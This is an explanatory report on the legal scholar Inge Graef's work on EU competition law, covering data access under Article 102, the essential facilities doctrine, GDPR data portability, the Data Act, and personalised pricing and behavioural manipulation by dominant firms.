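# Inge Graef on competition law, data and AI in the European Union

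## Who is Inge Graef, and which laws does she write about?

Inge Graef is a legal scholar at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. She works on competition law, the rules that stop firms from suppressing rivalry or abusing market power, and focuses on data. Search engines, social networks and online shops collect information about their users on a scale that newcomers struggle to match. Since starting her doctoral research in 2012, Graef has studied how European Union (EU) law should respond when a firm's strength comes from that information. She often looks beyond competition law to privacy law, consumer law and the EU's newer rules for digital companies.

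### Career and advisory work

After master's studies in Maastricht and Nijmegen, Graef did two traineeships, one at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, where she worked on competition and public procurement policy, and one at the European Commission's competition department, where she worked on investigations in the technology sector. Her Tilburg University staff profile also lists work as a paralegal in the Brussels competition practice of the law firm Allen & Overy.

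Graef earned her doctorate at KU Leuven in Belgium. A fellowship from the research fund FWO supported the project from October 2012, according to the Flemish research portal's entry *Inge Graef*. Her thesis dealt with competition law and the data that online platforms hold. It also covered how far competition policy can protect personal data for its own sake, regardless of any gain in economic efficiency, a question she has continued to explore. Kluwer Law International published the thesis in 2016 as *EU Competition Law, Data Protection and Online Platforms: Data as Essential Facility*. In 2015, her article on market power in data won the Young Writer's Award of the journal *World Competition*.

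Graef joined Tilburg Law School in 2017 and works in two of its research centres, one for law and technology (TILT) and one for law and economics (TILEC). In May 2026 Tilburg University listed her as Associate Professor of Competition Law, Vice Dean for Research at the law school and director of its graduate school. The European University Institute in Florence also uses "Associate Professor" in its entry *Inge Graef*. An online directory entry, also titled *Inge Graef*, has "Professor at Tilburg University" under her name but "Associate Professor" in the text below. "Associate Professor" is the accurate title, because in the Netherlands "professor" on its own normally means a full professor.

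Alongside her academic posts, Graef sat on the Commission's expert group on the online platform economy from 2018 to 2023. She has also contributed to policy studies for the Commission and for the Belgian, Dutch and German governments, on subjects including data sharing and the effectiveness of abuse-of-dominance enforcement. She leads the legal part of AI4POL, an EU-funded project on AI tools for regulators.

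### The Digital Clearinghouse

Graef also co-chaired the Digital Clearinghouse from 2019 to 2021, according to Tilburg University. In this forum, competition, data protection and consumer authorities discussed shared problems. In 2014 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the independent authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, had observed a tendency to apply the three bodies of law "in silos". It proposed the forum in 2016, and the authorities first met in Brussels on 29 May 2017. From 2019, a research centre at the University of Namur, Tilburg's TILT and the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, hosted the meetings together, according to the EDPS's *Digital Clearinghouse 2.0*.

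At the June 2019 meeting, for example, more than 25 authorities discussed two actions against Facebook, the EDPS (2019) reported. One was a February 2019 decision by the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, which objected to Facebook merging data from its various services and from outside websites without users' voluntary consent. The other was a joint action by consumer authorities, concluded in April 2019, over terms of use that did not make clear how the company earned money from users' data. Both actions concerned a free service provided in return for personal information, but one was based on competition law and the other on consumer law.

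Later meetings covered questions closer to Graef's own research. In November 2019 participants discussed a background note from Namur and Tilburg on data sharing. The note described tensions between the three legal regimes and ways they support each other. The EDPS (2019) summarised the aim as getting the most benefit from sharing while limiting the risks to privacy and autonomy and the risk of collusion. In June 2020 participants discussed market power, with a note from Tilburg on how much weight each regime gives to a firm's size and strength. They debated whether powerful firms should have heavier duties than others, which the EDPS (2020) called "asymmetric regulation". The EDPS credited these notes to the universities without naming individual authors, so they are weak evidence of what Graef thought.

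The authorities planned to meet again in autumn 2020, but the June meeting was the last. Nothing has fully replaced the forum. In a speech as head of the EDPS, *Key elements of the EDPS concept note 'Towards a Digital Clearinghouse 2.0'*, Wiewiórowski (2026) complained that the new digital laws mostly provide for cooperation "act per act", with no central mechanism to connect them. He added that one authority often has no legal basis for passing useful information to another, even when both are investigating the same conduct by the same company. He wants a successor with a permanent secretariat, and legislation to allow the exchange of information. The EDPS has conceded that such legislation is "not yet on the cards".

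### Article 102: dominance first, then abuse

The main competition rule in Graef's work is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two main treaties. It prohibits abuse of a dominant position where the abuse may affect trade between member states. Dominance itself is lawful, and a firm may reach it by making a better product. A competition authority therefore has to establish first that a firm is dominant and then that it has abused its position.

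The first is dominance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) describe it as economic strength that lets a firm behave, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. The authority normally begins by defining the market, which means identifying the products customers could realistically switch to. It then looks at the firm's share of that market. A share of 50% or more over a sustained period usually counts as evidence of dominance, while the Commission considers dominance unlikely, though possible, below 40%. For free services, the number of users or intensity of use may be a better measure than sales.

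Besides market share, the authority examines barriers to entry, because a large firm has little freedom if others can easily enter the market and undercut it. The Commission lists several data-related advantages that may keep rivals out, including access to unique data, the accumulation of data over time and the ability to process it well. Its example is AI development, where large, high-quality datasets and computing power are crucial. A firm's data can therefore help to prove that the firm is dominant. Whether keeping the data to itself is also an abuse is a separate and much harder question.

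Dominance is also an all-or-nothing finding, even though market power comes in degrees. Article 102 applies only to dominant firms, so a company with a modest market share can treat its customers badly and still not be covered by it.

The second step is abuse, which takes two main forms. **Exclusionary abuse** harms consumers indirectly, by shutting out competitors. Suppose one ice-cream maker supplies nearly every beach kiosk in a country and pays the owners to stock no other brand. Holidaymakers may notice nothing at first, but rival makers lose access to customers, and in time prices rise or choice shrinks. The law firm White & Case explains in *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* that such conduct is unlawful only if it departs from "competition on the merits", meaning roughly competition through better or cheaper products, and is capable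 of having exclusionary effects. The authority therefore need not wait until the rivals have gone.

**Exploitative abuse** harms customers directly. Suppose a single ferry company serves an island and charges fares far above its costs. Its passengers pay too much, even though it has pushed no competitor out. This type of abuse comes first in the treaty's list of examples, in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), which describes it as imposing unfair prices "or other unfair trading conditions". Those last words are important for digital markets, where customers may pay no money and any unfairness lies in the terms on which the service takes their personal data.

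The Commission accepts that the same practice can be both exclusionary and exploitative, but its 2026 Guidelines, adopted on 3 September to replace guidance from 2009, deal with exclusionary abuse. Only their chapters on dominance and justifications also apply to exploitation, so anyone arguing that a firm exploits its users through data has less official guidance to rely on.

Even after an authority has found that a firm is dominant and its conduct harmful, the firm can defend itself by showing an objective justification. It may argue that the conduct was necessary, for instance to keep a system secure, or that it produced efficiencies that outweigh the harm. For an efficiency defence to succeed, the gains must be verifiable, consumers must receive a fair share of them, the conduct must be indispensable to achieving them, and effective competition must remain.

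### The laws around competition law

Article 102 is a general prohibition that authorities apply case by case, usually after the conduct has begun. Investigations can take years. Other EU laws also apply to data, and some of them set detailed duties in advance.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applicable since 2018, governs how organisations use information about identifiable people. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent, to use this information, and people have the right to see and correct their data and sometimes to have it deleted or moved. These rules apply to a local sports club as well as to a social network with billions of users. The GDPR also has a different starting point from competition law, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data as a right, whatever the effect on markets.

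Consumer law is a group of directives that EU countries write into their national law. The directives forbid traders from misleading or pressuring consumers or holding them to unfair standard terms. They protect people as buyers and users, and a trader does not have to be dominant to break them.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets obligations and prohibitions for gatekeepers, the large platform companies that the Commission has designated because businesses depend on them to reach customers. It aims to keep digital markets open and fair without requiring proof of abuse in each case.

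The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products, from cars to farm machinery, access to the data those products generate. Users can also have the data sent to someone else, such as an independent repairer. The Act also makes it easier to switch cloud providers.

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. It bans some uses, including certain forms of manipulation, places safety and transparency duties on others, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. An amendment of July 2026 moved the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). The amendment also expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, according to the law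 firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

| Law | Who enforces it | Before or after harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 102 TFEU | The Commission, national competition authorities and courts | Mostly after: authorities examine a particular firm's conduct |
| GDPR | National data protection authorities and courts | Duties apply from the start; authorities often step in after a complaint or breach |
| Consumer law | National consumer authorities and courts | Bans apply from the start; enforcement mostly follows the conduct |
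| DMA | The Commission, with support from national authorities | Before: designated firms must comply without any finding of abuse |
| Data Act | Authorities that each member state chooses | Before: firms must provide for access and switching |
| AI Act | National authorities and the AI Office | Before: many duties apply before a system reaches the market |

These laws overlap by design. The Commission notes in its Guidelines that a firm complying with one of them can still infringe Article 102. A penalty under another law does not necessarily prevent a second one under competition law. The Court of Justice allows double punishment only if the rules make it foreseeable, the authorities coordinate their proceedings and run them close together in time, and the combined penalties match the seriousness of the offence.

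A company that makes the most popular fitness watch might keep the heart-rate readings to itself. A wearer could ask for a copy under the GDPR and have the readings sent to a rival training app under the Data Act. If the company had hidden what it does with the readings, a consumer authority could intervene. A competition authority could examine whether refusing the rival app direct access is abusive, but it would first have to show that the company is dominant. The DMA would apply only if the Commission had designated the company as a gatekeeper for a relevant service, and the AI Act only if an AI system were involved. Each law has a different claimant and a different test, and the results may differ.

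Graef has recently suggested that the EU may have too many such routes. With her Tilburg colleague Friso Bostoen, she distinguishes between platforms' power over markets, over individuals and over society. In *A typology of platform power and its regulation*, Graef and Bostoen (2026) conclude that gaps remain despite the recent legislation: enforcement is slow and complex, and the rules focus relatively little on power over society. They suggest considering whether to combine the rules for platforms, give a single regulator the power to enforce them, or do both, rather than add another law. That suggestion and her work on data access, pricing and platforms all concern which of these laws should apply when control of data gives a firm power.

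## When must a dominant firm share its data?

Even a dominant firm may generally choose whom it deals with. To make one share data under Article 102, a competition authority must identify the market the data belongs to and meet a test that the EU courts reserve for exceptional cases. Graef's early work addresses both problems. She later turned increasingly to statutory rights to access some data without that test.

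### A market for data that nobody sells

Under current standards, an authority can define a product market only if someone sells the product and someone buys it, as Graef explained in *Market Definition and Market Power in Data* (2015). A search engine's record of what people type and click does not meet this test, because the company uses the record to improve its results and target advertising, and sells the advertising, not the record. The Commission had defined markets for data only where companies traded it. In *Data Aggregation in the Competition Law Analysis* (2016), Graef gave the examples of digital maps in the TomTom/Tele Atlas merger and financial information in Thomson/Reuters.

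This can leave an authority with little to examine. When Google bought Nest, which makes smart thermostats, they did not compete in any product market, yet the purchase may have improved Google's access to data about consumers' behaviour. Graef proposes that authorities define a potential market for data alongside the markets for services. Companies would then count as competitors if they compete for the same input, even when their products differ. Pamela Jones Harbour, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, had made a similar suggestion in her dissent over Google's purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick.

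An authority would still have to measure power in such a market. Graef thinks the volume of data is a poor guide. Extra data brings diminishing returns, and much of it goes stale, so a stable user base and a good algorithm matter too. She would look at how well a firm turns its data into money, using its share of the turnover of all firms in the potential market. As an alternative, she lists signs that nobody is likely to challenge the firm:

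- the data is a significant input into the end product;
- the firm keeps it exclusive;
- few or no substitutes are available;
- a newcomer could not viably collect a comparable dataset.

The question of substitutes came up in a US dispute between Twitter and PeopleBrowsr, an analytics company that had lost its full access to tweets. PeopleBrowsr argued that Facebook offered no comparable public record of what users felt and whom they influenced.

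The last two signs are similar to what a rival must prove to get access. If an authority uses the same evidence to show that a firm is dominant and that its data is indispensable, the finding of dominance adds little protection against mistaken intervention.

### The essential facilities test

The essential facilities doctrine requires a dominant firm, under strict conditions, to give rivals access to something they cannot compete without. Taladay (2023) notes in *Essential Facilities and the Zombie Apocalypse* that lawyers often trace the doctrine to a 1912 US Supreme Court ruling on a railway terminal, though the Court has arguably never recognised it. The EU courts have gone further, mainly in four cases.

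In *Bronner* (1998), Oscar Bronner, an Austrian newspaper publisher, wanted a much larger rival to carry his paper in its home-delivery network. The Court of Justice said that access must be **indispensable**, with no actual or potential substitute. Bronner could use the post, shops and kiosks. It was not enough that his own delivery network would lose money at his small circulation, because he would have had to show that a second network was uneconomic even for a paper as large as his rival's.

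The refusal must also be likely to **eliminate competition** from the firm requesting access. The General Court eased this condition in *Microsoft* (2007), where Microsoft had withheld information that rival server software needed to work properly with Windows. The court held that eliminating all *effective* competition was enough, so the condition could be met even if a few rivals survived in niches.

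Where intellectual property protects the facility, the courts also look for a **new product**. In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters in Ireland and the UK refused to license their programme listings to a publisher for a comprehensive weekly television guide, which viewers wanted and nobody offered. *IMS Health* (2004) concerned a map that divided Germany into 1,860 zones for reporting medicine sales. The Court of Justice said there that a rival must intend to offer something new for which there is potential demand, and not just copy the owner's service. In *Microsoft*, the General Court loosened this condition as well, accepting that holding back technical development could harm consumers enough to satisfy it.

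Finally, the dominant firm must have **no objective justification** for refusing. The courts keep these conditions strict to protect freedom to deal, property rights and incentives to invest, according to a study by Japan's Institute of Intellectual Property (2026).

### Competition within a market or to replace it

Graef applied this doctrine to online platforms in her doctoral thesis, *Data as essential facility* (2016). She asks which kind of competition an authority wants to protect. Competition *in* the market takes place between similar services and tends to produce sustaining innovation, meaning better versions of what exists. Competition *for* the market comes from a newcomer whose different product makes the leader's less important, and it tends to produce disruptive innovation.

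Mandatory access mainly helps competition in the market, but it may weaken competition for the market, because a firm that can rely on the leader's data has less reason to invent something that does not need it. Graef was wary of this trade-off in *Stretching EU competition law tools for search engines and social networks* (2015). She wrote that Google and other internet companies seemed to have done more to reduce Microsoft's power than the Commission had by forcing Microsoft to open up its technology. She thought social networks and mobile apps might already be reducing Google's power in the same way. That was too optimistic about social networks, which have not replaced Google in search.

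She chooses between the two by how easily other firms can enter the market. When barriers are low, even a firm with a very large market share may face pressure from firms that could replace it, so an authority has less reason to step in. The case for access is stronger when a leading firm's users supply data that improves the service, the better service attracts more users, and newcomers cannot break into this cycle.

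This reasoning matters most for the new-product condition. Applied strictly, the condition denies access to a rival that only wants to run a better version of the same service. That is sensible if someone could realistically replace the leader with a different product, but otherwise it shields the leader from the only competition it might face. In *Rethinking the essential facilities doctrine for the EU digital economy* (2019), Graef again called for a doctrine that fits the economic interests at stake, and named data and search rankings as assets that rivals might seek access to.

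### A search engine asks for query data

Suppose a new search engine asks the dominant one for its data on what people searched for, which results they saw and which they clicked.

Indispensability would probably be the hardest condition to meet. The newcomer might soon learn enough about common searches from its own users, but it might wait years to see a rare query twice. The dominant firm would reply that other search engines have built up their own query data, and that under *Bronner* the newcomer's small size is irrelevant. The authority would therefore need evidence that even a large rival cannot produce good results for rare queries without the dominant firm's data.

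It would next have to show that the refusal is likely to eliminate effective competition in search. Access cases usually involve two markets, one for the facility and one for the product that depends on it. Here there seems to be only one, because the search engine does not sell its query data. But the Court accepted in *IMS Health* that the first market can be hypothetical, and Graef's potential market for data could be that first market.

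If the dominant firm holds intellectual property rights in its data, the authority may also have to identify a new product that access to the data would make possible. A copy of the dominant firm's service would not qualify, but a search engine that handles a small language much better might, especially under the looser approach in *Microsoft*.

Searches reveal illnesses, debts and much else, so privacy would be the obvious justification for refusing to share search data, but it may not be decisive. In a 2020 article, Graef cited the UK's competition authority, which had recommended that Google open its click and query data to rival search engines and believed Google could do this without transferring personal data.

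Overall, the request would be difficult but could succeed. Graef, Wahyuningtyas and Valcke (2015), in *Assessing Data Access Issues in Online Platforms*, reached a similar view of such claims in general: the EU requirements are strict, but in some scenarios a firm that refuses access to data will probably be liable. The DMA has since given rival search engines a more direct route by requiring designated search engines to share such data.

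### How later rulings narrowed *Bronner*

Since 2021 the Court of Justice has narrowed the range of cases in which the *Bronner* test applies. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), telecoms rules already required the former monopoly to let competitors use its local lines, and it gave them access on unfair terms. The Court held that *Bronner* covers only refusals of access, so the Commission did not have to show that the lines were indispensable.

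In *Lithuanian Railways* (2023), the state railway had torn up 19 kilometres of track towards Latvia after a large customer considered moving its freight to the Latvian railway. The Court treated this as destroying a facility rather than refusing access to one. The railway also did not own the track, and public money had paid for it, so there was little private investment to protect.

*Why you often don't need the essential facility doctrine*, a post published by the legal publisher Lexxion, drew on the opinion of the Court's adviser in *Slovak Telekom*, who took the view that *Bronner* applies only to conduct with both the form and the effect of a refusal. After the judgment, a second Lexxion post, *Online platforms and the essential facility doctrine*, predicted that authorities would need *Bronner* in only a limited number of cases.

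In *Alphabet v Enel X* (2025), known as *Android Auto*, the Court considered Google's refusal to let Enel X's app work on Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's dashboard screen. Enel X is part of an Italian energy group, and its app lets drivers find and book electric-car chargers. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million for the refusal. As the law firm Noerr explains in *Easier access to non-essential digital platforms and other facilities*, the Court held that *Bronner* still applies if a firm developed its infrastructure solely for its own business, so a rival must prove that access is indispensable. If the firm developed a platform for others to use as well, the rival need only show that access would make its app more attractive to consumers.

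Google could still justify a refusal if the app would endanger the platform's security or making it work was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to develop what was missing within a reasonable time and could ask for an appropriate payment.

For data, *Android Auto*, a post on a Wolters Kluwer blog, goes too far in calling the judgment a "possibly final" chapter for the essential facilities doctrine. A search engine that has never opened its query records to outsiders can say that it built them for itself, and *Bronner* then still applies. Twitter once gave outsiders full access, so a company in its position would find that harder to argue. The distinction may encourage firms to keep their data closed from the start.

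Graef wanted authorities to adapt the conditions to the market, but the Court has mostly left them unchanged and applied them to fewer cases. Her framework therefore remains most useful for data that a firm has kept entirely to itself.

### Would forced sharing discourage investment?

The main objection to forced sharing is that it may lead firms to spend less on collecting data. Competitors could later claim the dominant firm's data, so they could wait for it instead of collecting their own, and the dominant firm would have less reason to collect it.

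Graef and the Tilburg economist Jens Prüfer reply that some data markets discourage investment when nobody shares. In *Governance of Data Sharing* (2021), they argue that such markets tend to "tip" towards a single firm and that tipping inhibits innovation. They build on a model by Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller. According to TILEC's *Jens Prüfer on steps towards implementing mandatory data-sharing into law*, tipping gives both the challengers and the dominant firm less incentive to innovate. A challenger cannot catch up however much it spends, so the leader faces little competitive pressure.

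In *The European Data Act*, Tombal and Graef (2025) discuss compensation for sharing data that rises with the data holder's investment and falls when the data is a by-product of its business.

The reply is convincing for search queries, which people produce by using the service, but weaker for data such as digital maps, which a company may have paid thousands of people to collect. The reply also relies on a theoretical model, so an authority would still need evidence that the particular market has tipped or is about to.

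### What Article 20 lets users take with them

Article 20 of the GDPR lets individuals obtain personal data they have provided to an organisation in a common, machine-readable format and pass it to another, or have it sent directly where technically feasible. The right applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract, but the organisation does not have to be dominant.

A music-streaming service holds data that a listener supplied, such as an email address and playlists. It also observes which songs the listener plays and skips, and from that it infers, say, that the listener likes sad jazz on Sundays. Graef (2016), in *Data Portability at the Crossroads of Data Protection and Competition Policy*, thought it unclear whether "provided" data included observed data. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities issued guidelines that included observed data but excluded inferred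 data, which is often the most valuable to a competitor.

Article 20 also does not cover a company's non-personal business data, and it is unclear whether users can demand a continuous feed or only a single transfer. A user's file may include information about friends. Facebook argued in 2011 that its trade secrets prevented it from handing over everything it held on a user. Graef observed that competition law can apply to all types of data, but only where a dominant firm abuses its position by restricting their transfer. She saw competition law and Article 20 as complementary.

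Graef's view of the purpose of data portability has shifted somewhat. In *Data Portability and Data Control*, Graef, Husovec and Purtova (2018) argued that it fits badly with data protection as a fundamental right and is better seen as a tool for competition and innovation, partly because Article 20 applies regardless of what the recipient does with the data. The legal scholar Orla Lynskey disagreed, because control over one's own data is a central aim of data protection. By 2020 Graef was calling portability a "hybrid" that serves both purposes.

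The label affects how much a powerful firm must do. In the 2020 article, Graef wanted firms with market power to offer continuous, real-time transfers and smaller ones to meet only the basic standard. Critics could object that a fundamental right should not depend on a company's size. She answered that competition restrains powerful firms less, so their users need more protection, and that small firms would still have to meet the GDPR's minimum.

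She also warned the Commission against relying on data portability when approving mergers. In 2016 the Commission cleared a diabetes venture between Google and Sanofi partly because patients would be able to move their data, although the EU had not yet adopted the GDPR. Graef suggested making compliance a condition of approval, so that the Commission could act if data protection authorities did not.

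Even a stronger right may do little for competition. Few people seem to use it, and those who do may take their data to the largest firm. In one economic model that Graef cites, easier switching can lead consumers to give an established firm more data in the first place. Also, when someone brings data to a new search engine, everyone who uses it gets slightly better results, but that person has no reason to consider the benefit to others. The number of people who move their data will therefore be too small to stop a market from tipping.

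For this reason, Graef and Prüfer want the law to require sharing between companies in data-driven markets. They offer three ways to organise it. First, a new European Data Sharing Agency could investigate and enforce, while national competition authorities take the decisions. Second, the national authority best placed to handle a case could decide it for the whole EU, with a European board coordinating. The third option leaves investigation and decisions to national authorities and gives enforcement to the agency. Under all three, someone would still have to decide which data to share and at what price.

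### Who can demand data under the Data Act?

The Data Act deals with a narrower problem. Manufacturers can design machines so that only they can access the data the machines produce, and then sell services that depend on it, as the think tank Bruegel explained in *How to fix the European Union's proposed Data Act*.

| Who can ask | For what | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| A user who owns, rents or leases a connected product | Data from using the product and related services | The user may not use it to develop a competing product |
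| A business chosen by the user | The same data | It may have to pay, may not develop a competing product, and cannot be a DMA gatekeeper |
| A public body | Data for an exceptional need | The body must justify the request |
| A customer of a cloud service | The data needed to switch provider | The customer receives the data and arranges the move |

The new search engine would gain almost nothing from these rules, because it cannot request data on its own initiative and a search engine's query records are not data from a connected product. RadicalxChange's *A comment on the Data Act* called the ban on using the data to develop competing products the draft's biggest limitation and doubted that a dynamic industry needed it. The final Act kept the ban, but an independent repairer may still use the data to compete with the manufacturer's repair service.

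Graef and Husovec commented on the draft in their 2022 paper *Seven Things to Improve in the Data Act*. Graef assesses the final text more fully in her chapter with Thomas Tombal. They welcome the attempt to set common terms for compulsory sharing between businesses, but find its scope much narrower than it looks. The terms do not apply to older laws, including the GDPR's rule on direct transfers.

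They also see many ways for a data holder to delay. The holder and the recipient must agree on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Small and medium-sized recipients pay no more than the cost of making the data available, but larger ones may also have to contribute to the holder's investment and profit. A holder that may wait for agreement on price can stall, while a recipient that gets the data first has little reason to negotiate. A dispute body should decide within 90 days, but its decision binds the parties only if both agreed to that beforehand. Tombal and Graef would have made it binding. A reluctant holder may also claim that disclosure would expose trade secrets, or cite privacy, since the Act gives little guidance on data that is both shareable and personal.

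Tombal and Graef are also concerned about enforcement. In cross-border cases, the country where a company has its main establishment takes charge. The same arrangement under the GDPR left Ireland and Luxembourg with many of the largest cases. Tombal and Graef recommend that competition authorities coordinate enforcement at national level, because these authorities have experience in setting terms of access. The EU's data protection authorities wanted their own national members to have that role.

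In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Data Act as part of its Digital Omnibus, separately from the AI Act changes adopted in July 2026. It proposed merging several other data laws into the Data Act, limiting public bodies' requests for data to public emergencies and easing some of the rules on switching cloud provider. It also proposed giving companies another ground for refusing access, the risk that their trade secrets would leak to countries outside the EU with weaker protection.

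## When does personalised pricing or manipulation become an abuse?

A firm with detailed data about its customers may be able to work out how much each would pay, or when they are least likely to resist an offer. Graef has asked whether a dominant firm that takes advantage of this knowledge commits an exploitative abuse. In 2018 she mostly set out the questions an authority would have to answer, and in 2021 she proposed a test.

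### What personalised prices do to buyers

Price discrimination usually means selling the same product at different prices although it costs the same to supply. In *Algorithms and Fairness*, Graef (2018) starts from the three degrees that economists distinguish. In first-degree or "perfect" discrimination, the seller charges each customer the most they would pay. In the second degree, the seller offers several versions and lets customers choose, as airlines do with business and budget tickets. In the third, the seller sets different prices for groups it can easily recognise, such as students or pensioners.

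First-degree price discrimination used to be largely theoretical, because sellers could not know the most each customer would pay. Loyalty cards and online tracking now let them estimate that amount, and Graef calls the result personalised pricing. She acknowledged in 2018 that nobody knew how common it was.

Suppose a product costs 2 per unit to make, and three people would pay up to 10, 8 and 4 for it. If the seller has to charge everyone the same price, 8 is the most profitable. The first two people buy, and the third goes without. The first has a consumer surplus of 2, the difference between the 10 that person would have paid and the price of 8. A seller that knows each person's limit charges them 10, 8 and 4 instead.

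| | One price of 8 | Prices of 10, 8 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 2 | 3 |
| Seller's profit | 12 | 16 |
| Consumer surplus | 2 | 0 |
| Total gain | 14 | 16 |

With personalised prices, the third person gets the product and the total gain rises, but the seller takes all of that gain. Graef points out that an authority must therefore decide whether to protect total welfare or the consumers' share of it.

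Competition can also lower prices. When several sellers have data on the same people, each may cut its price to customers it would otherwise lose, and everyone may end up paying less. For these reasons Graef opposes a general ban on personalised pricing. She thinks authorities should assess each case individually and worry most about concentrated markets.

### Why Article 102(c) fits consumers badly

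The treaty's list of abuses includes discrimination, but the wording suits business customers. Article 102(c) applies when a dominant firm treats its "trading parties" differently in equivalent transactions and so puts them at a competitive disadvantage. If a flour mill overcharges one bakery, that bakery may lose customers to the one next door. Train passengers don't compete with each other, so one who pays too much is not put at a competitive disadvantage.

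The Court of Justice has not always required a competitive disadvantage. In *United Brands* (1978) it applied the clause to banana prices even though the distributors were in different countries and did not compete with each other. Later rulings restored the requirement. In *MEO* (2018) the Court added that charging one customer more than its competitors does not in itself show that competition is distorted.

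The Commission has twice used Article 102 against discrimination between consumers. It imposed a symbolic fine on the organisers of the 1998 football World Cup in France over ticket sales, and in *Deutsche Post* (2001) it stated that conduct that harms consumers directly can be an abuse. Neither decision settles the question. The World Cup case involved discrimination by nationality, a particular concern in the EU's single market. In *Deutsche Post* the Commission also found harm to business customers, and the case never reached the EU courts.

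Graef sees "no convincing reason" to keep consumers outside Article 102(c). If the courts disagree, she suggests using Article 102(a), on unfair prices and terms, or the article's general prohibition, because the treaty's list of abuses only gives examples. In *To discriminate or not to discriminate* (2019), Botta and Wiedemann also favour a case-by-case approach over a ban. But researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition studied the EU case law on price discrimination and found almost no room to use Article 102 against the harmful effects of personalised pricing. After *MEO*, that seems right for Article 102(c). Article 102(a) is more promising because it does not require the victims to compete with anyone.

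### What other laws leave open

Before turning to competition law, Graef checks whether other laws already solve the problem. The GDPR gives people the right to object to profiling for direct marketing and the right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. The second right has exceptions, including explicit consent, so data protection law allows a firm to personalise prices once the customer has agreed and the firm meets the GDPR's other requirements.

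Consumer law mainly regulates how a trader presents a price. A trader may set any price, provided it informs the customer properly. For example, a trader that learns through profiling that someone is running out of time to book a flight may not falsely claim that only a few tickets are left, whatever price it charges.

National anti-discrimination laws forbid different treatment on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin or religion, and EU rules deal with nationality and residence. In 2015 the Commission began investigating claims that Disneyland Paris offered its cheapest deals only to residents of France or Belgium, and the park changed its booking procedures the following year. None of these laws stops a firm from charging some people more simply because they are willing to pay more.

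Graef would still rely first on data protection and consumer authorities, which can make firms tell people about personalised prices. Firms might then avoid personalising prices for fear of bad publicity. But she doubts that information is enough, since people who understand an offer may still act against their own interests. She also rejects adding personalised pricing to the EU's blacklist of commercial practices that are always unfair, because some buyers gain from it. Competition law could address individual cases that these rules miss, even where the firm has fully informed its customers. One relevant factor, which she takes from the OECD, is how long the exploitation is likely to last, since it may end without intervention if new sellers can easily enter the market.

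EU consumer law has since moved towards disclosure. Under the Omnibus Directive, which has applied since May 2022, online traders must tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. Ganesh, in *Law and economics of price personalization*, also wants more transparency to maintain consumers' trust, and would prohibit personalised pricing only where it misallocates resources. According to the Max Planck project, transparency rules help with some concerns but do not address consumers' vulnerability, the subject of Graef's next article.

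### From pricing to manipulation

Graef (2021), in *Consumer Sovereignty and Competition Law*, proposes treating some personalisation by dominant firms as an abuse. She applies the argument to behavioural manipulation as well as personalised pricing, and calls the two practices together "personalised exploitation".

Graef uses "manipulation" to mean steering people into purchases they would not otherwise have made, or not on those terms. A shop might add an overpriced, inferior product to its page so that the expensive model beside it looks like good value. Personal data lets a firm choose which trick to use on each customer and when to use it. Typing patterns, for instance, can indicate that someone is nervous, sad or tired.

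Graef considers manipulation worse than personalised pricing because it interferes with how people form their preferences. She treats any personalisation based on something other than willingness to pay as manipulation. This distinction is hard to maintain, because it would make manipulation include a bookshop recommending novels by genre, and because the two practices overlap when, for example, a tired customer is also willing to pay more. A finding of abuse therefore has to depend mostly on her other conditions.

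Graef bases her case for using competition law on consumer sovereignty, the idea that consumers' choices should determine what firms produce. She draws on a US theory by Neil Averitt and Robert Lande, in which antitrust law keeps a range of options available and consumer law protects people's ability to choose between them. She thinks this division breaks down when a dominant firm can steer demand. Its customers stop rewarding better rivals, so manipulation weakens competition as well as harming the people manipulated. This is plausible, but she presents no evidence of how often it happens. An authority would need such evidence to show a harm that consumer law does not already cover.

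Graef finds a legal basis in earlier cases on unfair terms. In *SABAM* (1974), the Court of Justice asked whether a Belgian copyright society had imposed conditions on its members beyond what it needed to protect their rights. In *DSD* (2001), the Commission objected to a German recycling company charging for all packaging that carried its logo, even when customers showed that they had not used its service. Both decisions weighed the dominant firm's interests against those of its customers. Graef would similarly ask whether the extent of personalisation is proportionate.

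### Vulnerabilities that change by the hour

Consumer law already protects vulnerable people, but mostly as fixed groups defined by features such as age or disability. Graef wants the law to treat vulnerability as dynamic, because almost anyone can be vulnerable at some point in the day. She draws partly on 2020 guidelines from the Dutch consumer and competition authority (ACM). Consumer law normally judges a practice by its effect on an average consumer. The ACM reasoned that as a trader targets its offers more narrowly, the relevant group shrinks, possibly to a single person.

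The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, in force since February 2025, is closer to the older approach. It covers AI systems that take advantage of a person's age, disability or particular social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. Ordinary tiredness is not on that list, although a separate ban on manipulative techniques might cover some cases. Both bans apply whether or not the firm is dominant.

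Graef applies the ACM's reasoning to Article 102. Under her **personalised welfare standard**, an authority would assess how personalisation affected the consumers whose vulnerabilities the firm exploited, and would not offset their losses against other customers' gains. Suppose a dominant shopping platform learns when each user is most exhausted and shows advertisements at that moment. The authority would examine the effects on the users the platform targeted this way, and better offers to everyone else would not cancel the harm at this stage.

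Personalised pricing or manipulation becomes abusive when it leads people to make choices they would not otherwise have made and causes them substantial harm. The harm can be substantial in extent, such as large extra costs or a clear loss of quality, or in nature, as when a firm interferes with people's ability to decide freely.

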